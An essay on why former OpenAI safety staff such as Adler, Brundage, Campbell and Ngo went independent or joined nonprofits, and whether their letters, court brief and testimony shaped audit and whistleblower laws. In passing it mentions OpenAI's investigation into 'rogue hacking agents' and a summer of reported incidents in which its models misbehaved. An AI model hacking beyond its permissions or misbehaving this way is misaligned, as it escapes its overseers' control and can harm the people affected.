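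Adler also said that he would rather have fewer companies in the race, because each new one makes coordination harder and spreads safety talent more thinly. This is a good argument against founding another lab, even one devoted to safety, but a much weaker one against joining an existing lab, which adds no competitor. A critic could reply that safety staff help a lab release products faster and look more responsible than it is, but Adler didn't argue this in the interview.

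When Labenz asked what people inside the labs should do, Adler said he wanted more of them to push for clear public commitments, to volunteer a first draft when nobody else had written one, and to hold their company to them. He didn't tell them to resign. He praised Anthropic for listing its commitments on one web page, so that everyone can tell what is and isn't a promise. Brundage had told most people to take a job at OpenAI if they could get one. So neither man seems to think that lab work is wrong in itself, and refusal to join the race is at best a plausible private reason for their not returning to a lab.

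### Burned bridges

Perhaps the labs would not rehire them. Adler was one of twelve former OpenAI employees who filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that its nonprofit should keep control. He has since criticised OpenAI's testing, written against its plans for erotica and publicly graded its safety practices, so few managers there would want to rehire him.

But the evidence that criticism keeps people from being hired across the industry is weak. Leike's criticism was about as harsh as any in 2024, and Anthropic hired him within two weeks. One of the twelve people who joined the court case also works at Anthropic. Even OpenAI has kept up relations with some of its critics. At AVERI's launch, Brundage named OpenAI among five companies whose API credits it accepts, and MINT Research adds Microsoft to the list. In January 2026 OpenAI also rehired Barret Zoph and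 Luke Metz, who had left to help found a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, although neither had publicly criticised OpenAI's safety work.

Criticising a lab probably rules out being rehired there, but it may help someone get a job at a rival. None of the four who left OpenAI in 2024 has described applying for a lab job, so it is unknown whether they would have got one.

### Why not join an existing nonprofit?

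Campbell did join an existing nonprofit, Eleos. When she resigned, she wrote that she would take a break, then talk to many people about the gaps in AI safety and policy before committing to a role. She published a list of questions that interested her, including what to do about possible AI sentience and how people might cooperate with AI systems that have something like preferences. Eleos works on these questions, which made joining it easier. Its fixed topic was probably an advantage for her, because OpenAI no longer had a place for this research.

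Campbell may have had to give up some research. Eleos was recruiting generalists through MATS for a programme of events, including a workshop to introduce legal experts to AI welfare. A managing director normally spends a good part of the week on hiring, money and events, but how she divides her time isn't public.

Brundage is the more puzzling case because he had been willing to join a nonprofit or be hosted by one. He doesn't seem to have explained publicly why he chose to found one instead, but his farewell post contains some hints. He thought the nonprofit sector had a huge opportunity to do more work on measuring AI progress. He found existing proposals for handling international competition over AI especially bad or vague, and thought "AI for good" projects suffered from a lack of technical expertise in civil society and government. Someone with these views is more likely to want to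 start an organisation than join an existing one.

AVERI changed direction several times before its launch, so Brundage may well have decided to run an organization before he knew exactly what it would do. A lack of other groups working on auditing may therefore not explain why he founded it. Before the launch, he wrote on his website that leading an unannounced nonprofit took up most of his time. As a founder he could change its direction himself, whereas at a think tank he would have had to persuade a manager each time. If so, he didn't join an existing nonprofit because it would already have had an agenda, and he hadn't yet settled on his own. This explanation fits what he published, but he hasn't confirmed it.

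Brundage also didn't have to choose between AVERI and other people's organisations. He kept his part-time posts at several of them, and wrote in *Some Very Important Things (That I Won't Be Working On This Year)* that he might still advise others on the subjects he had dropped.

#### Pay

Low pay is a weak explanation for why they didn't join existing nonprofits. Eleos' job advert *Research Scientist* lists a salary of $201,634 to $428,982, depending on seniority. Eleos also pays employees' full health insurance premiums and matches their pension contributions up to 6 percent of salary.

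An Eleos employee at the bottom of that range would earn almost the same amount as Payor's grant. But after paying for a sponsor, computing and health insurance, a solo researcher would probably have only about $164,000 of that grant left before tax. The Eleos employee would have about $214,000 including the pension match, about $50,000 a year more, and Eleos would also pay the employer's half of payroll taxes.

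One advert from one small organisation can't show what the sector pays, and many think tanks surely pay less. The labs presumably still pay more, mostly through equity. That could explain why someone would choose a lab over Eleos, but not why they would work alone.

#### Voice and management

A think tank may want its researchers to stick to an agreed line, and people who have just left a job with publication review would be wary of another one. None of the former staff has given this as a reason, and some have kept publishing under their own names while working in an organisation. Roots of Progress lists recent essays from Adler's newsletter, including one that criticises OpenAI's investigation into its rogue hacking agents, so he was still publishing under his own name in the summer of 2026, around the time Guidelight released its grades. Brundage also kept his Substack going while he was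 building AVERI. But neither man had a boss at a nonprofit who might have objected, so their experience may not carry over to a junior employee.

Wanting to avoid management can't explain Brundage's choice to found AVERI either. According to MATS's *Miles Brundage (Miles)*, he leads its team, sets its strategic direction and builds its partnerships. He had been a manager at OpenAI, so he knew much of what the job would involve.

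That guess is more plausible for Ngo, who combines mathematical theory, political essays and short stories. Hardly any nonprofit would want all three from one employee. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had paid people for years to study what agents are, but in early 2024 it announced that it was turning towards policy and public communication. So an obvious place for him to work on theory was disappearing just as he became available. It is unknown whether he ever wanted a job there, and he doesn't seem to have explained why he still works alone.

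### The costs of working alone

Brundage and Adler both ended up working with colleagues. Neither has published an account of solo work as lonely, badly paid or full of paperwork, so these common explanations for leaving it need other evidence.

The evidence is strongest for access to the labs. Adler could test GPT-4o only after OpenAI released it to the public. Eleos cites its prerelease evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as an example of its researchers' work. AVERI received or negotiated an invitation to help audit Google DeepMind's work. Companies have good reasons to prefer organisations over individuals, because an organisation can sign a confidentiality agreement, store data securely and still be there if its lead researcher leaves.

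Companies do sometimes give individuals access. Labenz was one of the outsiders whom OpenAI asked to test GPT-4 before its release. But such invitations are usually for a single project, and a company can stop inviting a person much more quietly than it can exclude an institute that reports on its work every year. According to Lawfare's summary of their conversation, Brundage and Rozenshtein discussed how AVERI manages the tension between getting close to the industry and staying independent of it. Solo researchers face less of that tension, mostly because few companies let them get that close.

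The work may also need several people. Brundage told Kahn that good auditing would take "dream teams" that combine staff from an audit firm, a company that tests computer security, an AI safety nonprofit and perhaps a university. If he believed this in 2025, he had to find or build an organisation, however he felt about working alone. Guidelight's assessment of five companies would also have been a lot of work for one person.

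Lacking colleagues is an obvious drawback of working independently, but the evidence for it is indirect. Brundage used part of his farewell post to recruit people. Adler and Campbell both became fellows at Roots of Progress, where writers discuss ideas with each other and get comments from professional editors. Several hundred people apply each year, but most never worked at a lab, and they may want readers more than company.

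Short grants and administrative work are less convincing as reasons for founding an organization. Many solo grants last a year or less, but AVERI's fundraising target covered only two years. Founding also adds paperwork, since a director has to deal with payroll, a board and tax filings, while an independent researcher with a fiscal sponsor writes an occasional report. People who hated administration would do better to join an existing nonprofit. Campbell did, though her job there probably includes much of the administration.

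Funders seem to give organisations more than individuals, as Tallinn did in 2025, but that money has to support a whole team. Nobody has published how many former lab employees applied for solo grants and failed, so it isn't known whether funders pushed them into organisations. Brundage also announced his plan for a nonprofit before he left OpenAI, so no funder could have turned him down as an individual by then.

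Ngo's research avoids most of these disadvantages. He can develop a theory of agency without access to unreleased models and write a story without a research team.

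## Does independent work change what companies and governments do?

Since 2024, former lab staff have asked companies and governments for many changes, some of which have happened. This doesn't show that the former staff caused them, because state officials, legislators, charities and the companies' own employees often wanted the same changes at the same time. Dates rule out their influence in some cases, since a company can't have adopted a policy in response to a letter published later.

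### The right-to-warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

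The signatories argued that AI companies know a lot about the dangers of their systems and have little duty to share it. They said that until governments oversee these companies effectively, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. But they said broad confidentiality agreements let staff raise concerns only with the company that may be ignoring the problem. They asked companies to commit to four principles.

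| What they asked for | The closest thing that exists | When it began |
|---|---|---|
| No bans on criticism about risks, and no threats to vested equity | OpenAI released most former staff from non-disparagement clauses and promised not to cancel vested units | May 2024, before the letter |
| An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body | OpenAI's hotline; the internal channels that California requires of the largest developers | Hotline before the letter; California's law in January 2026 |
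| Freedom to raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected | OpenAI's release of former staff covers opinions, but no law covers this in full | May 2024 |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes fail | Nothing comparable | |

OpenAI made its main concessions before the letter. It later told California's attorney general that it had set up a whistleblower hotline in the months after the November 2023 board crisis. VentureBeat reported that the company announced a new Safety and Security Committee a week before the letter, and The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Altman sat on it. OpenAI was probably responding to the resignations of Leike and Sutskever and to the scandal over its exit agreements. No frontier lab seems to have adopted all four principles.

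The letter may have had more influence on legislators. A year later, California's SB 53 gave some staff the kind of whistleblower protection the signatories had wanted. Illinois followed in July 2026 with its own protections and confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But the idea can't have originated with the letter, because the California Senate had passed an earlier bill with whistleblower protections in May 2024, which Governor Newsom vetoed.

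Neither companies nor legislators have accepted the fourth request, which would let an employee decide when a danger justifies publishing a company's secrets. The signatories tried to limit this by agreeing that staff should use an anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. A company could still object that one mistaken employee might publish something that helps criminals or rivals. The signatories' case depends on whether the official channels work, which nobody outside the labs can check yet.

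Fast Company Middle East asked at the time, in *OpenAI insiders' latest open letter is a warning against AI*, whether such letters were bringing diminishing returns. Unlike most, this letter made specific requests, so readers can at least check what happened to them.

### The former employees' brief

On April 11, 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees tried to join Musk's lawsuit against the company through an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders offer to help a court decide a case. Lessig, the Harvard professor who had advised the letter's signatories, filed it for them. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* lists Adler, Ngo and Campbell, but not Brundage. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright had also signed the letter.

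Their argument started from OpenAI's structure. Since 2019, a for-profit company had raised money and sold products under the control of a charity's board. The charity's duty was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, so its board could turn down a profitable product or, as it did in 2023, dismiss the chief executive. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would turn the for-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the charity would no longer control. A PBC's directors have to balance its public purpose against shareholders' interests, but usually only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong.

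The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) reports that the twelve said taking control from the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate" its mission, because the nonprofit would lose oversight of the company that develops the AI. According to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025), they also said it would betray the trust of staff and donors who had joined or supported OpenAI because of its commitments. Todor Markov, one of the twelve, also accused Altman of misleading employees, The Decoder reported.

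OpenAI told Fortune that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that it was adopting the same structure as Anthropic, where some of the signers now worked. The comparison raised a fair question about consistency, but it didn't answer the complaint about broken promises, because Anthropic had never told its staff that a charity would control it.

The court didn't accept the brief. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) wrote that it contained factual assertions and didn't help her understand the legal issues. She was deciding whether Musk would have a valid claim if the facts he alleged were true, so new facts from other people couldn't help much. Encode, an advocacy group, had filed its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) earlier, when Musk was asking the court to block the restructuring. The restructuring's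 effect on the public was directly relevant to that request, and the court let Encode take part.

Four days after the judge refused the former employees' brief, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI announces its plan, and Encode asks to file a brief against it |
| Early March 2025 | Gonzalez Rogers refuses to block the plan but offers an early trial |
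| April 9 | Nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petition California's attorney general |
| April 11 | The twelve former employees file their brief |
| By April 23 | More than 30 people, nine of them former OpenAI employees, write to the attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| May 1 | Gonzalez Rogers refuses the brief but lets the claim that OpenAI broke a charitable trust go ahead |
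| May 5 | OpenAI says the nonprofit will keep control |

The brief was probably less important than the order of events makes it look. OpenAI (2025) said it had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general, and didn't mention its former staff. A company has little reason to credit its critics, but the attorneys general did have more power than the former staff. They supervise charities and can go to court to stop one from misusing its assets. Delaware's attorney general had intervened in Musk's case months before the brief.

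OpenAI also had reason to worry about the court. The judge refused the injunction and wrote that the relief Musk wanted was "extraordinary and rarely granted", Courthouse News reported. But according to Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, she also indicated that briefly blocking the restructuring would not be unfair if Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. A delay could be expensive, because investors in a $6.6 billion funding round could ask for their money back if OpenAI hadn't restructured by October 2026.

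The brief therefore deserves only a little credit for the reversal. The former employees' letter went to a better audience, the attorneys general, who could act on the plan. Goldman (2025) reports that its signatories warned that the restructuring would remove key safeguards. Former staff could also tell officials what OpenAI had promised when it hired them, which a charity lawyer wouldn't know. But nobody has published evidence that the letter changed either attorney general's position.

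Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) quoted the former employees' brief, which called nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard", to show that the company had protected its mission since 2019. OpenAI had until recently planned to remove that safeguard.

The former employees got only part of what they wanted. According to OpenAI's letter, the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. But OpenAI kept the rest of its plan, including ordinary shares in place of capped returns. PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* quotes board chair Bret Taylor calling the result "extremely close" to the existing structure, while Altman said investors were happy to keep funding the company. When OpenAI completed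 the change in October 2025, the two boards had almost the same members, so the nonprofit is less independent in practice than it is in law.

The courts never decided whether the twelve were right. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late and didn't rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that the jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict, and Musk's lawyer said he was preparing an appeal.

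### Testimony

In September 2024, three months after the right-to-warn letter, Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He asked for whistleblower protections and independent testing of models before and after release.

This testimony was much more specific than anything in the letter. Lying to Congress is a crime, and OpenAI could have contradicted Saunders. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, but Congress doesn't seem to have passed it. Grassley had championed whistleblowers in other industries for decades, so he might well have introduced it without Saunders's testimony.

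Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, also testified at Musk's trial that there had been concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that lawyers asked Altman about a statement by Murati that he would tell different people opposite things. None of the three had been on the safety or policy staff, and their evidence couldn't affect a verdict about deadlines. Investors and regulators can still use it, and can give it more weight than an essay because opposing lawyers could challenge the witnesses.

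### The audit laws

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Under the law, SB 315, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, starting in January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Companies must publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and auditors check that the companies follow them (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). Auditors don't have to judge whether a framework is any good, so a company that makes modest promises could pass more easily than one that makes ambitious promises.

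NetChoice, a technology trade association, had told Illinois legislators that the audits were impossible on this timetable because the necessary auditors didn't exist (NetChoice, 2026). It was partly right, since Brundage and his coauthors also think nobody can yet carry out the most demanding audits. But the Illinois requirement is closer to the basic audits they think are already possible.

Former lab staff may have helped most by weakening this objection, since legislators can require a service more confidently when some organisations already know how to provide it. *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, a repost of a WIRED report, quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill. He expected labs to use the big accounting firms, but said they might also turn to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which include METR and AVERI.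 Former OpenAI employees founded both.

Nothing published seems to show that Brundage, Adler or any other former lab employee drafted SB 315 or advised on it. The drafters had plenty of other sources, because the bill built on the California and New York laws, as Dougherty (2026) reports, and New York had initially passed a similar audit requirement. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously and the Senate nearly so. With margins that wide, it is hard to argue that a few outside experts changed the outcome.

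In September 2026, California regulated AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. SB 813 lets the state approve "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 requires auditors who assess compliance with state law to register from 2029. An audit can help a company limit its legal liability. Days after signing the bills, Governor Newsom ordered officials to move some deadlines up by about a year and to consider placing approved verifiers inside frontier labs.

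The links to former lab staff are easier to trace here, but they mostly formed after support for SB 813 had begun. An analysis for the California Legislature names Fathom as the bill's sponsor, meaning the organisation that promoted it. Fathom also funds Brundage's institute, AVERI, but it was already backing the bill in early 2025, before he had announced AVERI. Dean Ball was among the bill's first public supporters, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office, but he joined OpenAI only in 2026.

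AB 1405 has a rule similar to the cooling-off period in the auditing paper. An auditor can't assign people to an audit if they had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company within the past 12 months. If the rule already applied, Robinson couldn't help audit OpenAI's launch safety work until late 2027. But US law has had such a rule for financial auditors since 2002, so California's legislators may not have got the idea from Brundage and his coauthors.

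The labs' own support probably mattered more. OpenAI backed both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), and Anthropic reportedly backed them too. The labs had little to lose from laws that don't force them to be audited and may help them in court. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, opposed the bills. It feared a patchwork of state rules and warned that a state designation gives an auditor credibility it may not deserve, much as Scholl had argued about credit rating agencies.

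Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told reporters that industry shouldn't "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Wisor used almost the same phrase in Illinois. Former lab staff have helped explain why self-assessment fails, but by 2026 the argument against it was common. OpenAI had also reported several incidents that summer in which its models misbehaved, which gave Californian legislators another reason to act.

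### Leaving or staying

Few results can be traced to independent work, which raises the question of whether these people would have achieved more by staying. Participants in the Alignment Forum thread on whether fewer safety people should quit debated this in early 2025. The case for staying is strongest at a careless company. Even if its leaders won't pay for expensive precautions, many cheap ones may still be available, such as another test before a release or better records of what a model does. Ten employees who know the company's systems can propose these, build them and notice when someone switches them off, while outside the company they could only ask for them.

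People who favour leaving reply that a job inside doesn't guarantee influence, as the Superalignment team's missing computing power showed. They add that outsiders can speak freely, that the public believes them more readily, and that they can serve every lab at once. Suppose that someone inside a lab has a 10 percent chance each year of persuading it to adopt a safeguard. An outsider with only a 2 percent chance at each of five labs would, on average, win the same number of adoptions:

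1 × 0.10 = 5 × 0.02

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the two sides' disagreement. Someone who thinks an outsider's chance is closer to 0.1 percent should stay. The calculation also treats all labs as equally dangerous, though safeguards at the careless lab may reduce risk more than those at the other four combined. A law would change the answer in the outsider's favour because it would bind all five labs, including those that would ignore advice.

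A lab loses little when a safety researcher leaves if it hires someone equally careful to fill the job, and the public gains an expert who can speak publicly. Safety staff who are hard to replace have the best reason to stay, as long as the company still lets them do the work. Campbell no longer expected that at OpenAI.

A person's influence, whether inside a lab or outside it, probably shrinks as more people do the same thing. Three safety researchers matter much more when they are the last ones at a lab than when they are among a hundred, and the first former employee to explain how testing works adds more than the fiftieth. This favours having some people in each place over a general rule that everyone should leave or stay.

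Brundage's career is evidence for both sides of this question, since he could propose outside audits while he worked at OpenAI but couldn't credibly have run an institute for them there.

Lab employees can also call for change publicly without leaving. Four current OpenAI employees signed the right-to-warn letter, and Nanda signed it under his own name while working at Google DeepMind. Independent researchers can help employees by publicly demanding the changes those employees are asking for privately. For example, an employee who wants better records has a stronger case if auditors will soon ask to see them.

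### Can outsiders rely on former staff?

The most damaging objection is that former staff's inside knowledge goes out of date. Saunders told senators about security weaknesses he had seen before he left OpenAI that February, and the company might have fixed them by the time he spoke. But the former employees' brief was no less reliable for being written years later, because what OpenAI promised its recruits in 2020 has not changed. Old inside knowledge is mainly unreliable when it concerns what the newest models can do or how a lab tests them now.

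Former staff may also hold a grievance or have a rival's interests in mind. OpenAI raised the second concern when it noted that some of the brief's signers worked at Anthropic, and it told the attorney general in a letter that many of its detractors stood to profit if it failed. Such motives are a good reason to check a claim, but not to reject it. In Adler's case, Guidelight graded OpenAI highest and Anthropic near the bottom, which counts against both suspicions.

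Selection bias is harder to correct for than any one person's motives. Former employees who think their old company is careful have little reason to say so publicly, so the public hears mostly from the unhappy ones. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged criticism, which biased the record the other way. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and outsiders can learn very little about what most former staff believe by counting critical statements.

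A desire for attention is a weaker explanation. Kokotajlo, for instance, was willing to lose his equity, which would have been a very expensive way to get publicity. But a sacrifice shows only that someone is sincere, and sincere people can be wrong about how dangerous a company is. Fame can also change what people write after they first speak out, because alarming posts spread much further than careful ones.

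### What would settle it

The most useful evidence on the OpenAI restructuring would be the files of the two attorneys general and the minutes of OpenAI's board. If officials had raised points that only former employees had made, the former employees would deserve much more credit. For the audit laws, researchers could compare successive drafts with dated comments from Brundage, Adler and others, and look for clauses that appeared only after one of them suggested the wording.

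The effect of leaving rather than staying is harder to test. A researcher could compare how long labs test their models, and how often they break their own safety rules, before and after safety staff leave. But people tend to leave companies that are already getting worse, so the researcher would wrongly attribute the decline to their departure. Departures for unrelated reasons, such as illness or a partner's new job, would give a fairer test. There are only a few frontier labs, so even a careful study might find nothing clear.

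It should become easier to judge whether former staff are reliable. If they publish specific, dated claims about what a lab does, auditors in Illinois may be able to confirm or contradict some of them from 2028. An audit could show, for instance, that a lab skipped a test it had promised to run. It couldn't test Robinson's broader complaint, because a company can follow its own framework and still build systems too quickly.
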